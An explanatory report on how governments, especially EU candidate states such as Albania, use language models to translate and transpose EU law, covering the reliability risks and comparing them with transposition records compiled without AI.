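# Reliability risks when governments use language models to draft and transpose legislation

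## What does a government do when it transposes EU law, and where do language models come in?

A member state of the European Union transposes an EU directive by writing it into national law. Ministries and parliaments do this article by article, and a state that wants to join the EU must do it for all of EU law before becoming a member. Some officials now use language models for parts of this work. Language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, are trained on large amounts of text and produce text by predicting what comes next. They can translate an EU act, compare it with a national statute, or draft a statute that brings national law into line with it. They can also make mistakes in any of these tasks that are hard to notice, and any mistake that a parliament passes into law stays in force until someone finds it and changes the law.

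### What a candidate state owes

The two main kinds of EU legislation are regulations and directives. A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in the member states, according to *European Union regulations*, a summary page on EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of law. A directive requires states to achieve a result but lets them choose how. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* gives the example of the 2003 directive on working time, which sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on the working week. Each state then writes the rules that employers follow, generally within two years.

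By the deadline, states must send their national measures to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission checks the measures against the directive's aims and can take a state to the Court of Justice over them, as EUR-Lex's *Transposition* explains. A government can meet the deadline with a law that lacks conformity, meaning that it does not achieve everything the directive requires. Going further than the directive requires can also be a fault. Some directives set only a minimum, so a state may add stricter rules, which critics call gold-plating. Others set a standard that states may neither undercut nor exceed, so the same extra rule can be lawful under one directive and a breach under another.

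A candidate state is a country that the EU has formally accepted as an applicant for membership. It must adopt, implement and enforce the acquis, which the European Commission's *Chapters of the acquis* describes as all current EU rules. The Council of the EU's *Negotiating Framework* (2024) for Moldova requires the country to align with the acquis progressively before accession. Officials in candidate states often call this work "approximation". Regulations do not apply directly in a country outside the EU, so Association4U's *Methodology on EU law compliance check and tables of compliance drafting*, an EU-funded guide for Ukrainian civil servants, tells them to write national provisions for regulations as well as directives.

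A candidate that brings a new official language into the EU also has to translate all EU legislation in force. The EU must publish the translation in a special edition of its legal bulletin, the Official Journal, by the day the country joins. The European Commission warns that nobody can enforce the law against individuals without this publication. European Pravda's *Kyiv will take the Albanian path to EU membership* (2024), based on confidential drafts of the negotiating frameworks, reported that Ukraine would have this duty and Moldova would not. Moldova's official language is Romanian, which the EU already uses.

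*Seven years of translating EU legal acts*, an Estonian account of that country's preparations for joining the EU, notes that translated regulations gain legal force on accession, while the content of directives still has to be passed into national law. A drafter may therefore catch an error in a translated directive, but an error in a translated regulation goes straight to the courts and the public.

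Human checks on these translations have therefore been extensive. When critics said that the translations Croatia had given its neighbours in 2010 contained errors, the Croatian Foreign Ministry replied that these were unofficial working versions. An official text still needed editing in Croatia, proofreading at the EU Publications Office and examination by lawyer-linguists, who check that a legal text has the same meaning in each language. The lawyer-linguists began work on the Croatian acquis only in early 2012. Even so, *Acquis terminology in English–Georgian translation* notes disputes over the quality of translations made without AI, and requests for corrections, in almost every acceding state. In October, Euronews' *Lost in translation* (2026) reported that Montenegro's accession also faces a language barrier.

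### From the EU act to the statute book

Međak and Vehar (2022), in *Handbook on the Legal Approximation*, describe the procedure that Moldova follows and discuss a rule that makes a good test case. Directive 2019/1, on national competition authorities, requires the maximum fine that an authority may impose on a company for a cartel or an abuse of market power to be at least 10% of the company's total worldwide turnover. A country may therefore set a higher maximum, but not a lower one.

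If a directive has no official version in the national language, transposition starts with translation. A language model can produce a readable translation of the whole directive in minutes, but it might write that the fine, rather than the maximum fine, must be at least 10% of turnover. That sentence would read well and look plausible in a competition law, but it would turn an upper limit on punishment into a compulsory minimum. Dropping the word "worldwide" would be harder to notice, and it could reduce the maximum fine for a multinational to a share of its domestic sales.

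The drafters then work out which EU acts apply and what national law already contains. Međak and Vehar insist that drafters use the latest version of each act, because the EU constantly amends and repeals its legislation, and that they search for related acts. For example, the fines directive belongs with an older regulation on competition enforcement, and transposing the directive may also mean amending laws on the courts or administrative procedure. They warn in particular against leaving two domestic laws that prescribe different penalties for the same offence. A language model can search a statute book and list the provisions that touch on a subject. But it may work from a repealed version of the directive, or miss a conflicting penalty because nobody gave it the relevant statute.

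This comparison is slow, which explains much of the interest in automating it. *The role of AI in the EU accession process* (Kurdgelashvili, 2025) reported in July 2025 that Moldova's legal experts still did it largely by hand. Commission staff use an in-house tool, GPT@EC, to assess how far candidates' laws match the acquis, according to two officials who spoke to Politico and are cited in the Serbian report *Evropska komisija koristi veštačku inteligenciju za ubrzanje procesa pristupanja* (2026). *Bruxelas usa IA para acelerar adesões à União Europeia* (Laranjeira, 2026) reports that candidates have asked for caution.

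The results of the comparison go into a table of concordance, which sets each provision of the EU act beside the national provision meant to implement it. Moldova's internal government version has columns for the EU text, the national draft, the degree of compatibility, the differences, comments and the authority responsible. The Ukrainian form described by Association4U uses five grades: complies, does not contradict, partially takes into account, does not comply, or not regulated. A model can fill in the rows and propose the grades. The obvious mistake would be to grade a national provision as "complies" when it covers only half of what the directive requires.

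A tool that simply matches text against text could also report a gap where none exists. For example, the EU directive on zoos lets a state either license zoos or set up a system of regulation and registration. Once the state has chosen, the other option no longer applies, and Moldovan drafters mark it "inapplicable", but the tool could report it as missing. Such errors matter because later officials rely on the table. Međak and Vehar call earlier tables the only reliable record of how far a law is aligned, and they recall countries that claimed alignment during negotiations until somebody drew up the tables and found otherwise.

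Copying a directive's wording does the most harm when the drafter writes the national rule. If a directive says that national authorities will create adequate conditions for something, a statute that repeats the phrase doesn't transpose it. The drafter has to name the authority, the steps and the requirements. A model asked to turn a directive into a national law can very easily repeat the phrase instead, because the result resembles both legislation and the source. Many directives also ask only for sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A model will supply a figure on request, although choosing it is a political decision. The figure also has to go in the right legal instrument. In Moldova, a maximum fine belongs in a law, and a bylaw may only set out how to calculate the amount.

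Međak and Vehar also warn against copying a neighbouring country's law. Moldovan drafters naturally look to Romania, which has the same language and has already transposed the acquis, but Romania's institutions are different and its law may contain mistakes. A language model could cause the same problem because its Romanian-language training text probably contains far more law from Romania than from Moldova. Its drafts may therefore follow Romania's solutions without anyone having decided to borrow them.

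The draft then goes to legal revision, where Moldova's Centre for Legal Approximation checks it against EU law, looks for missing provisions and issues a declaration of compatibility. The Centre's advice is consultative, but a draft cannot proceed without the declaration, and the Centre must send back any draft whose table is incomplete. A model could help by flagging provisions that the table does not mention. If it flags nothing, though, a careless reviewer might take that as proof of conformity when the model has only repeated a misreading already in the draft.

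The text keeps changing after that, as other ministries comment and members of parliament propose amendments. Each change must be checked against the table because, in the handbook's words, "a single word can alter the entire essence of the proposed law". Software can track the versions and a model can summarise what each amendment does, but the summary could wrongly describe a change from "shall" to "may" as stylistic.

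Finally, after the law is adopted, the drafters update the table to match the published text, and the government sends the Commission a second template with columns for comments from Moldova and the EU. The Commission works in English with candidates, so Moldova has to supply English versions of the laws it cites. The questionnaire Moldova received in April 2022 alone had 2,191 questions, and it returned its full answers in May. A model can translate the statutes quickly, but its translation may match EU law more closely than the statutes do. If a statute in force provides that an authority "may" act and the translation has "shall", Commission officials will approve a duty that Moldovan law does not impose.

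### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a program takes a stretch of real text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions the model has picked up grammar, legal phrasing and a great many facts, because all of them help with prediction. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. To write, the model computes probabilities for the next token given everything before it, the software picks one, often with an element of chance, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

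P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in the product of probabilities measures whether the passage is true or matches a directive. Accuracy affects the result only indirectly, to the extent that training has made accurate continuations more probable than inaccurate ones. In capable models it very often has, which is why they are useful.

But a fluent sentence can misstate the law. In the fines rule, for example, the words "the maximum fine is not" could be followed by either "less than 10%" or "more than 10%". Both phrases are common in legislation, and both produce good legal prose here. When a person's drafting is clumsy, a reader has some reason to suspect that the drafter misunderstood the law. That clue is mostly missing with a language model, because it writes equally smooth sentences when it gets the rule backwards.

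Retrieval is the usual remedy. The operator stores the real texts in a database, cut into passages. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages that resemble it most closely and adds them to the model's prompt, so that the model answers from them. This gives the model current law that may be missing from its training data, and it lets a lawyer look up the passage behind an answer. But the search can return an outdated version, or find the competition regulation and miss the directive on fines. Even with the right passage, the model still generates its answer token by token and can depart from what the passage says.

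### Hallucination, semantic drift and vendor dependence

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that its sources do not support. Suppose a ministry asks a model to complete the table for the fines directive, and the model enters Article 47 of the national competition act as the matching provision, although the act ends at Article 40. A reviewer would have to open the act to find the error, because the table alone does not show it.

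Semantic drift is a change in legal meaning between source and output that leaves the text fluent and plausible. Međak and Vehar use the example of an EU rule under which the authority "shall issue" a greenhouse gas permit if it is satisfied that the operator can monitor and report its emissions. If "shall" becomes "may", an operator who meets the condition no longer has a right to the permit. No provision is missing, and looking up the reference will not reveal the error, because the article exists and deals with the right subject.

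Vendor dependence is a state's reliance on a supplier whose model, prices, terms or access the state does not control. Suppose a ministry has translated half of the EU's environmental law with one company's model, and lawyers have approved the terminology. The company then replaces the model, and the new one translates "permit" with a different word. A law and its bylaw now appear to require two different documents from the same factory. The ministry may want to finish the job with the old model, but only the company can decide whether to keep it running.

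## Which governments already use language models for this, and what is known of the results?

Albania has gone furthest among the candidate states in using language models on the acquis, and nearly every figure on the models' performance comes from the Albanian government. The European Commission uses a model to check candidates' laws, according to two of its officials, and plans other tools for checking member states' laws. There is much more evidence of the workload in Montenegro, Moldova and Ukraine than of any AI system to handle it.

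### Albania's announcement and its tender

In December 2023 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that the country would use ChatGPT to prepare for EU membership. Rama said he had asked Mira Murati, the Albanian-born chief technology officer of OpenAI, for help in joining faster, and she agreed. Semafor's *ChatGPT could help a country get into the EU* (2023) described a plan to translate EU measures into Albanian, identify the national laws that had to change, and analyse the effects of changing them.

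Rama said the system would make "an army of translators and a battalion of lawyers" unnecessary, as Taylor (2024) reported in *Albania*. Rama also said he would present a successful test on 280,000 pages of EU legal measures at a summit in Brussels on 13 December.

At that point the state was still looking for a company to build such a system. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's digital services, had invited bids for a platform to translate EU legislation, compare it with Albanian law and help with drafting. SeeNews reported a budget of 242 million lek (about €2.4 million) and a bid deadline of 13 December, the day of the summit. It also reported a second tender with much the same scope and a deadline of 29 January 2024. Both tenders gave the winner nine months to build the platform and two years to maintain it. It is unclear whether the second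 replaced the first.

Euronews Albania's *Tender opened for AI project linked to EU integration* reported a ceiling of 279 million lek, or about €2.6 million, for the second tender. In its documents, AKSHI asked for a system that would sort EU acts by subject and priority, translate them, find gaps and inconsistencies in Albanian law, and draft legal changes to close them. AKSHI said the work was urgent because alignment with the acquis was still low and Albania was drafting a little over 60 alignment acts a year.

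The tender didn't mention ChatGPT, OpenAI or Murati. In March 2024 Taylor found that the government had announced nothing more about the ChatGPT plan, and OpenAI had not answered questions about whether it was still involved. Kokalari and Yeung, in *The Unexpected AI Unicorn in Europe*, still describe a formal agreement between the government and Murati, and Rama has continued to credit her. AKSHI also signed a partnership with Microsoft in 2024 that covers AI projects. It is therefore unclear whose model Albania now relies on.

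### What the Albanian module does

Albania's government presented a working AI module in early 2025, at an event in the prime minister's office. The module is part of the online platform that officials use to manage EU accession. *Protecting Human Rights in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Mazelliu, Xhaferaj and Curraj, 2025), a paper from two Albanian non-governmental organisations, lists the module's functions. It translates an EU act into Albanian, compares it with Albanian legislation, flags discrepancies and generates the table of concordance. It also tracks the progress of translation and alignment, and experts can correct its output.

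In CE Report's *AI to fast-track Albania's EU Integration, says Rama*, Prime Minister Rama says the module "transposes in real time" and shows the people who prepare texts for the government and parliament where Albanian law differs from EU law. But the functions that Mazelliu and colleagues list do not include choosing the authority, the procedure or the penalty, so drafters still have to make those choices.

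The Albanian government said at the launch that more than 1,400 integration experts use the platform every day, but that figure is for the whole platform, which existed before the module. Agjencia Për Mbështetjen e Vetqeverisjes Vendore, the state agency that supports local government, said only that the module "aims to provide a powerful digital assistant" to these experts. There is no public information on how many of them use the module or which of its functions they use.

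Albania has built a second system that searches for overlaps and conflicts among its own laws and bylaws. Rama gave the example of a person who is entitled to something under one law but cannot receive it because of another. The system could also help drafters find the conflicting penalties that Međak and Vehar warn about. AKSHI says it can handle every law available from the country's official publications centre, but AKSHI's description includes no figure for conflicts found or missed.

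The EU acts now going through the platform include the AI Act. AKSHI told Mazelliu and colleagues that it was using the platform to translate and adapt the act with help from EU experts, and that it expected the cabinet and parliament to adopt the resulting law by the end of 2026. If they do, anyone who reads Albanian will be able to compare a law produced this way with its source.

### Accuracy figures without a test

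The Albanian government has given three figures for the accuracy of the translations. In a speech the government published as *Albania Making Rapid Progress in Modernizing Public Administration Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Rama said that the model had started at 90% and had reached 99%. The speech seems to date from 2024, because it places 2023 one year in the past. In 2025 the official description of the module gave a lower figure, "over 97%", which Scan TV's *EU integration is being accelerated by artificial intelligence* repeated. The model may have got worse, or the 99% and 97% figures may measure different things, but neither the speech nor the description gives enough information to tell.

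Neither says what the percentage counts, and the number of errors depends on it. If the acquis has 250,000 pages with 20 sentences on each, it contains five million sentences. If 99% of them are correct, 50,000 are wrong, and at 97%, 150,000 are wrong. If the percentage counts words instead, a 30-word legal sentence would contain nearly one wrong word on average at 97%. The score might also come from software that measures how closely the output resembles an existing translation, in which case it would not count errors.

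A useful test would also need a sample of acts, a reference text or a panel of lawyers, and a way to separate serious errors from trivial ones, since a simple tally counts a misplaced comma the same as a "may" in place of "shall". The government has not said who judged the translations or which acts they judged, and there is no known published accuracy test. There is not even a percentage for the module's other functions. Yet an error in the automatic table of concordance could do more damage than a clumsy translation, because later officials rely on the table.

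Mazelliu and colleagues sought more information through freedom-of-information requests. AKSHI replied that it had assessed the ethical and legal impact of every AI system in advance and had assigned each to a risk category. The researchers found no public record of these assessments or categories. AKSHI also declined to give them the costs, saying that the information was classified and that the AI components were hard to separate from larger digital projects. It promised periodic reports on costs, risk assessment and results.

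Albanian may be a hard case for language models. Kokalari and Yeung point out that far less training text exists in Albanian than in English, French or German, so good results in those languages don't show that Albanian translations are equally good. They also worry that officials might accept the model's assessments uncritically and so lengthen the accession process. They quote the EU's ambassador, Silvio Gonzato, who called technology a help that would still need "a lot of human factor". The government similarly told journalists in 2023 that the system would assist people without replacing them, and the module lets experts revise what it produces. However, there is no account of how many translations the experts read or how much they change.

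Speed should be easier to measure than accuracy, and the tender documents give a baseline of about 60 alignment acts a year. Rama's speeches give no comparable figure for the period since the launch. In them he says that Croatia needed seven years for the process and promises that Albania will finish by 2027. *Albania moves one step closer to EU accession* (The New Union Post, 2026) reports that Albania had provisionally closed four negotiating chapters by 13 October 2026. The EU divides the acquis into more than 30 of these chapters, each covering a policy area. This is weak evidence about the module in either direction, since closing a chapter also depends on reforms and on the agreement of the member states.

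Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) argues that Albania's AI projects risk treating symptoms while deeper ethical and institutional reforms lag behind. No accuracy test could answer this objection, because even a perfect translation of an environmental directive will not give the country inspectors. A slow and expensive translation would not either, though, and the money saved could pay for some. The objection is strongest if the government presents fast translation as progress in areas where little else has changed.

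### The Commission's own use

The Commission's enlargement staff check candidate countries' laws with GPT@EC, a tool the Commission launched in 2024. *Evropska komisija koristi veštačku inteligenciju za ubrzanje procesa pristupanja* attributes this use to limited administrative capacity and a growing number of countries that want to join. There are no public figures on how often the tool's assessments agree with a lawyer's.

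When the Commission finished screening Ukraine's legislation, the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, said her team had compared more than 100,000 pages of Ukrainian law with EU law in less than a year, faster than ever before. Ukrinform's *Commissioner Kos*, which reported the announcement, does not mention AI, so it is not evidence that GPT@EC sped up the work.

Candidate states responded that AI should be used only for translation, Politico Europe reported on 18 June 2026. They have an interest in this limit because a candidate can check a translation into its own language but has much less control over an assessment made in Brussels. A mistaken finding of non-conformity could delay it by months. A mistaken finding of conformity could also harm it, because the country would join the EU with the gap still in its law, and the Commission could then take it to court.

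Limiting AI to translation would still let it affect the assessment, because the Commission reads candidates' laws in English. If a model mistranslates a statute's "may" as "shall", GPT@EC could correctly report that the English text matches the directive, and only someone who read the original could find the error.

The European Commission has promised dedicated AI tools to help check how member states transpose EU law and to find possible gold-plating. The promise appears in a short passage headed "Harnessing artificial intelligence" in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (COM(2026) 380), a policy paper of 28 April 2026. The Commission says these checks take time because each country's legislation reflects its own constitutional and administrative system. It plans to start a pilot project in 2026.

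The paper says that AI "will support – not replace – human assessment" and will be subject to strict safeguards. A footnote mentions excluding the risks of automated decision-making and ensuring good administration. The paper also says checks will be faster "without compromising accuracy", but it does not say how the Commission will measure accuracy or whether it will publish the pilot's results. There is no comparable public plan for enlargement officials' use of GPT@EC, although a candidate country has fewer ways than a member state to contest a finding.

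The same paper encourages member states to use AI to speed up transposition and monitoring. Under the paper, states that fail to explain how their national rules implement a directive could also face the same accelerated procedure as states that send no rules at all. A ministry under that pressure will be tempted to have a model write the explanation. If the Commission then checks the explanation with its own tool, the first careful human reading of the directive and the national rules may come when a company or a citizen relies on the directive in court.

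### Montenegro, Moldova and Ukraine

Montenegro hopes to join the EU by 2028 and must first translate the acquis into Montenegrin. Tuhina, in *Crna Gora u vremenskoj trci za prevod 170.000 pravnih akata EU*, puts the acquis at more than 170,000 pages, well below the 280,000 that Rama cited for Albania. Scan TV gave over 100,000. The totals probably depend on what each count includes, and the differences make it hard to interpret any claim that a given share of the acquis has been translated. Commission spokesman Guillaume Mercier told Tuhina that the Commission was in regular contact with Montenegro and was looking at the pace of the work.

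In October 2026 Euronews reported that Montenegro might not produce accurate translations of all EU laws in time. The Commission was therefore considering a derogation, a temporary exception to the normal rules, that could let Montenegro fill the gaps with texts in an existing EU language, most obviously Croatian.

Temporarily using the Croatian texts would have considerable advantages for reliability. Croatian is very close to Montenegrin, and lawyer-linguists have already checked the texts. A Montenegrin judge could read a Croatian regulation with little difficulty, which no one can promise of a rushed translation, whether by a person or a machine. But Croatian legal terms developed around Croatian institutions, and some may mean something different in Montenegro or nothing at all. Montenegro would also be binding its citizens, for a time, with laws that do not exist in their official language.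 A language model might help with the more modest job of adapting a checked Croatian text to Montenegrin usage, though there is no sign that the Commission or Montenegro is considering this.

Moldova doesn't have to translate the acquis, but it could use language models to compare laws or translate its own statutes into English. In July 2025 it had no structured AI system for comparing laws, which Kurdgelashvili attributed to limited infrastructure, funding and expertise. Moldovan officials also regarded the work as legal and political, which favoured traditional methods. Kurdgelashvili thought AI could cut the time and cost. This was a personal assessment, and it is now more than a year old.

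Ukraine has to translate the acquis as well as align its laws with it. It is unclear how much of the translation its government has completed, or whether language models were used. The Commission's quick screening does not help answer either question, because it concerned the Ukrainian laws that officials in Brussels had to read.

### Drafting with AI outside the EU

Governments elsewhere have gone beyond translation and comparison to drafting rules with AI. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI in writing and amending laws. The government forecast that this could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model write first drafts of federal regulations. According to meeting notes that ProPublica saw,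 the department's general counsel told staff that the rules only had to be good enough.

Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, has enacted an ordinance written by ChatGPT. In 2023 a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, asked the chatbot for one that would stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and Rosário did not reveal that ChatGPT had written it until after it took effect, the Associated Press reported. An AI draft can evidently pass through a legislature unnoticed, though that is not very surprising for a short ordinance on a simple subject.

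An ordinance on water meters has no official source to match, so its quality is largely a matter of opinion. Transposition is easier to test because lawyers can compare the national law with the directive provision by provision, so the lack of published evaluations in the accession cases is harder to excuse.

| Country or body | Task | Tool | Stage | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Translating the acquis, comparing it with national law, generating tables of concordance | AI module in the European integration platform | In use, according to the government | None known; official accuracy figures of 90%, over 97% and 99% cite no test |
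| European Commission | Checking candidates' laws against the acquis | GPT@EC | In use, according to two officials | None known |
| European Commission | Checking member states' transposition and finding gold-plating | Dedicated AI tools | Announced, with a pilot planned for 2026 | None known |
| Montenegro | Translating the acquis into Montenegrin | No AI tool confirmed | Derogation under discussion | Not applicable |
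| Moldova | Comparing national law with the acquis | No structured AI system in July 2025 | Largely manual at that date | Not applicable |
| Ukraine | Translating the acquis into Ukrainian and aligning national law | No AI tool confirmed | Unclear | Not applicable |
| United Arab Emirates | Drafting and amending laws | AI system of the Regulatory Intelligence Office | Announced in 2025 | None known |
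| US Department of Transportation | Drafting federal regulations | Gemini | Planned, according to ProPublica | None known |
| Porto Alegre, Brazil | Drafting one ordinance | ChatGPT | Became law in 2023 | None known |

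## How often, and why, do states transpose directives late or wrongly without AI?

The fair comparison for an AI-drafted law is the record of ministries working without AI. Between 2012 and 2023, member states missed about three in ten of their transposition deadlines. Their rate of incorrect transposition is much less certain, because the official figure is based only on cases the European Commission has opened.

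### How often states are late

Member states missed 5,902 of their 20,076 transposition deadlines (29%) between 2012 and 2023, according to *Enforcing EU law* (2024), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. In another 839 cases, a state reported national measures that were incomplete or did not comply with EU law. Nearly all of this period came before ministries could have used chatbots, so it is a cleaner baseline than the most recent years.

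The newest figures are no better. When a state breaks EU law, the Commission can open an infringement procedure, which starts with a letter of formal notice, continues with a second warning called a reasoned opinion, and can end in the Court of Justice. The Commission reported in an April 2026 policy paper that almost 70% of the procedures it opened in 2025 concerned late transposition, including 370 over the 36 directives due that year. If all 36 applied in all 27 member states, states missed 38% of 972 deadlines. Infringement cases of all kinds that ended in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly a fifth had lasted more than five.

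The European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard, which publishes regular statistics on the rules for trade and movement within the EU, seems to show a much smaller problem. Its transposition deficit is the share of directives that states have not fully notified to the Commission by the deadline. In December 2025 the deficit was 1.1% across 1,022 directives, just above the 1% target that EU leaders set in 2007.

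| Single Market directives | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition deficit, EU average | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| States within the 1% target | 22 | 13 |
| Average delay of overdue directives | 11.9 months | 9.7 months |
| Open cases over late transposition | 502 | 576 |
| Open cases over incorrect transposition | 192 | 291 |
| New cases over incorrect transposition in the past year | 40 | 92 |

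The transposition deficit looks small because it mixes new directives with hundreds that states transposed long ago. For the seven directives that fell due in the three months before the count, the deficit was 61.9%, or 117 missing transpositions out of a possible 189. Those 117 made up more than a third of all missing transpositions across the 1,022 directives. States rarely leave a directive untransposed permanently, but most miss the deadline. The average delay is shorter partly because many directives fell due just before the count and had not had time to become very late.

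*EU Regulatory Quality Index* (Stefopoulou and Karkatsoulis, 2025), a study for a network of free-market think tanks, examined 61 directives adopted between 2022 and 2024 and found that only 44.3% met their transposition deadlines. On average, 12.3 states had adopted at least one national measure for each directive. That average probably understates eventual compliance, because a directive adopted in 2024 would usually not be due until 2026.

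Lateness is easy to count because deadlines are fixed dates and states notify their measures through a database they share with the Commission. But the number of open cases overstates the backlog, because the Commission needs time to check late measures before it can close a case. In December 2025, 576 cases were open but only 316 transpositions were missing or partial.

### Why the error rate is unknown

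To find an incorrect transposition, somebody has to compare the national law with the directive. The European Court of Auditors describes two kinds of check. In a transposition check, officials establish whether the national measures cover each obligation in each article. In a conformity check, they assess whether those measures match what the directive requires. A competition law with a maximum fine of 5% of turnover would pass the transposition check, because it contains a rule on maximum fines, but fail the conformity check, because the directive requires a maximum of at least 10%. The Commission allows itself two years for a conformity check. Half of all checks, counting both kinds, overran their time limits, and the ones it outsourced took even longer.

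The official error rate is the conformity deficit, the share of Single Market directives that states have transposed incorrectly, which stood at 1.1% in December 2025. The rate appears to be based on a count of open cases. The Commission had 291 cases open over incorrect transposition, which is 1.05% of 27,594 (1,022 directives times 27 states). If so, a law that nobody has checked counts as correct. The Commission itself warns that it is still assessing many national measures and that only the Court of Justice can rule definitively that a transposition is wrong.

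The conformity deficit therefore rises and falls with the Commission's activity. In the year to November 2025, officials opened 92 cases over incorrect transposition and closed 46, while a year earlier they had opened 40 and closed 102. These counts are not fully consistent, since 192 open cases plus 92 new ones minus 46 closed makes 238, not 291. The new cases also cluster by subject. Of the 90 still pending in December 2025, 22 concerned the recognition of professional qualifications and 19 weapons and defence products, according to the European Commission's separate infringement statistics. The most likely explanation is that officials finished checking a few directives in many states at once, rather than that national drafting suddenly got worse.

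Many errors never appear in the statistics. The Commission often raises a suspected breach informally before it opens a case, and 74% of the informal dialogues it closed between 2012 and 2023 ended with the state complying without a formal procedure, according to the European Court of Auditors. States' explanations are also of little help to officials. A table that pairs Article 5 of a directive with Article 12 of a national act identifies the matching provisions but doesn't explain why they have the same effect. Since a Court of Justice ruling in 2019, the Commission has treated insufficient explanations as a failure to transpose. Some of the cases it classes as late may therefore concern laws that exist but that the state hasn't adequately explained.

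Errors that the Commission does pursue can take years to surface. A conformity check may take two years or more, so a mistake in a law passed today that a ministry drafted with a language model might not appear in the official figures until 2029.

Candidate states have no official error rate, because the Commission cannot open infringement cases against a country that has not joined the EU. The nearest substitutes are each government's own tables of concordance, which Međak and Vehar warn can be missing or wrong, and the Commission's assessments during accession negotiations.

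### What researchers found by reading the laws

Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016), in *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, came closer to a real error rate. They collected expert reports that Commission departments had paid for between 2007 and 2013. The reports covered 27 states and 65 directives, of which 22 concerned the environment, 18 justice and home affairs, 14 the internal market and 11 social policy. For each state, the researchers calculated the share of provisions that the experts judged correctly transposed, counting every applicable article or sub-article the experts had assessed.

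The same method would suit an AI-drafted law because it counts errors provision by provision, whether or not the Commission has opened a case. However, the score depends on the judgement of outside experts and on which directives the Commission chose to evaluate.

The ten central and eastern European countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 generally transposed directives faster than the older members, but not more correctly. The researchers had reports on whether authorities applied the rules in practice for only 24 directives. On these, the newer members did about as well as the older ones, except in social policy.

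Earlier case studies were more pessimistic. In *Complying with Europe* (2005), Gerda Falkner and colleagues followed six labour-law directives through the 15 pre-2004 member states, 90 cases in all, and found failures of application even where the law was in place. In 2008 they described social-policy laws in newer member states that remained "dead letters" because nobody applied them. Zhelyazkova and colleagues argue that research on a few directives in one policy area exaggerated the newer members' problems, though they also found those states behind on social policy.

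### What causes the failures, and what a language model could change

A state may transpose a directive late or wrongly because the responsible ministry lacks staff, misreads the directive, has trouble fitting it into existing national law, or serves a government that does not want the result. More than one of these causes can affect the same law.

Limited administrative capacity is the explanation with the most support in the research. Zhelyazkova and colleagues report that most empirical studies trace non-compliance to weak administrations or to poor coordination within ministries. A language model could plausibly relieve a shortage of drafters by quickly producing a first table of concordance and a first draft. It could also catch provisions that a drafter has missed, provided that its comparisons are reliable. Poor coordination is a different problem, because faster drafting would not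 shorten, for example, an environment ministry's four-month wait for the finance ministry's comments.

Staff shortages cannot fully explain late transposition, though. In mid-2026 the European Commission sent letters to 17 states that had not reported full transposition of a directive on work and residence permits for people from outside the EU, according to its *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. They included Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden, which are not known to be short of civil servants. Zhelyazkova and colleagues also could not explain the newer members' speed by the usual measures of capacity and political preference. Candidate states probably have more to gain from extra drafting capacity than member states, because they have to transpose decades of accumulated directives in a few years, while a member state gets a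 few dozen a year.

Directives are also hard to read. Stefopoulou and Karkatsoulis counted an average of 38.6 words per sentence in the directives they studied, while the EU's own writing guidance recommends about 20. They cite research which found that states comply significantly more often with clearer directives. A model can split a long sentence into its separate conditions and exceptions, which should help a drafter who has lost track of them. It helps less when the wording itself is ambiguous, for example because negotiators settled on a phrase that each side could read in its own way. A lawyer who notices the ambiguity can ask the Commission, which offers guidance and workshops on transposition. A model may pick one reading and draft a confidently worded article without mentioning the ambiguity.

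Clashes with existing law are harder to see. The EU's anti-discrimination directives require a reversal of the burden of proof, so that a defendant has to show there was no breach of equal treatment. A 2011 study by the consultancy Milieu, cited by Zhelyazkova and colleagues, found that some countries had not put this rule into their court procedures, and that this made it harder for courts to apply the principle of equal treatment. A drafter can easily make this mistake by putting the rule in a new equality act, marking the row in the table as complete and leaving the code of procedure that judges use unchanged. A language model could find the conflicting article if it were given the code. The justice ministry and parliament would still have to decide whether to amend the code, and they may dislike an exception to the general rule that claimants prove their case.

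A drafting tool cannot make a government willing to transpose a directive it opposes. Falkner and colleagues found that in some states the duty to comply usually outweighed domestic objections, while in others it competed with other political aims or officials neglected it. Delays in obeying court rulings also suggest that drafting sometimes matters little. As of December 2025, states took an average of 64 months to comply with rulings in the Single Market area, against a target of 18, even though the Court had already told them what they got wrong. Some of these rulings concern the conduct of authorities rather than the text of a law, and better drafting would not fix those either. The European Court of Auditors found that some states had paid financial penalties for several years without correcting the breach.

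A language model could help an unwilling government appear to comply with a directive. Zhelyazkova and colleagues point out that states report their own measures and may have reasons to exaggerate their compliance. Exaggerating convincingly used to take some work, because somebody had to write the law and the explanation of how it matches the directive. A model can produce both with little effort, whether or not the ministry intends to apply them. Well-prepared documents are therefore a weaker sign of good faith than they used to be, though there is no evidence that any government has used a model this way.

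### Rules that go further than the directive

Transposition can also fail when a state goes beyond what the directive requires. The Commission's definition of gold-plating covers stricter rules, a wider scope and unnecessarily burdensome procedures. A state might extend reporting duties meant for large companies to small ones, or require a paper form for something the directive lets people do online.

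Nobody knows how often states add rules that go beyond EU law when they transpose directives. States can mark these additions when they notify their measures in the shared database, but the European Commission says that in practice they do not. Governments may not want to draw attention to such rules. The Commission also complains that businesses blame the EU for burdens that national politicians chose.

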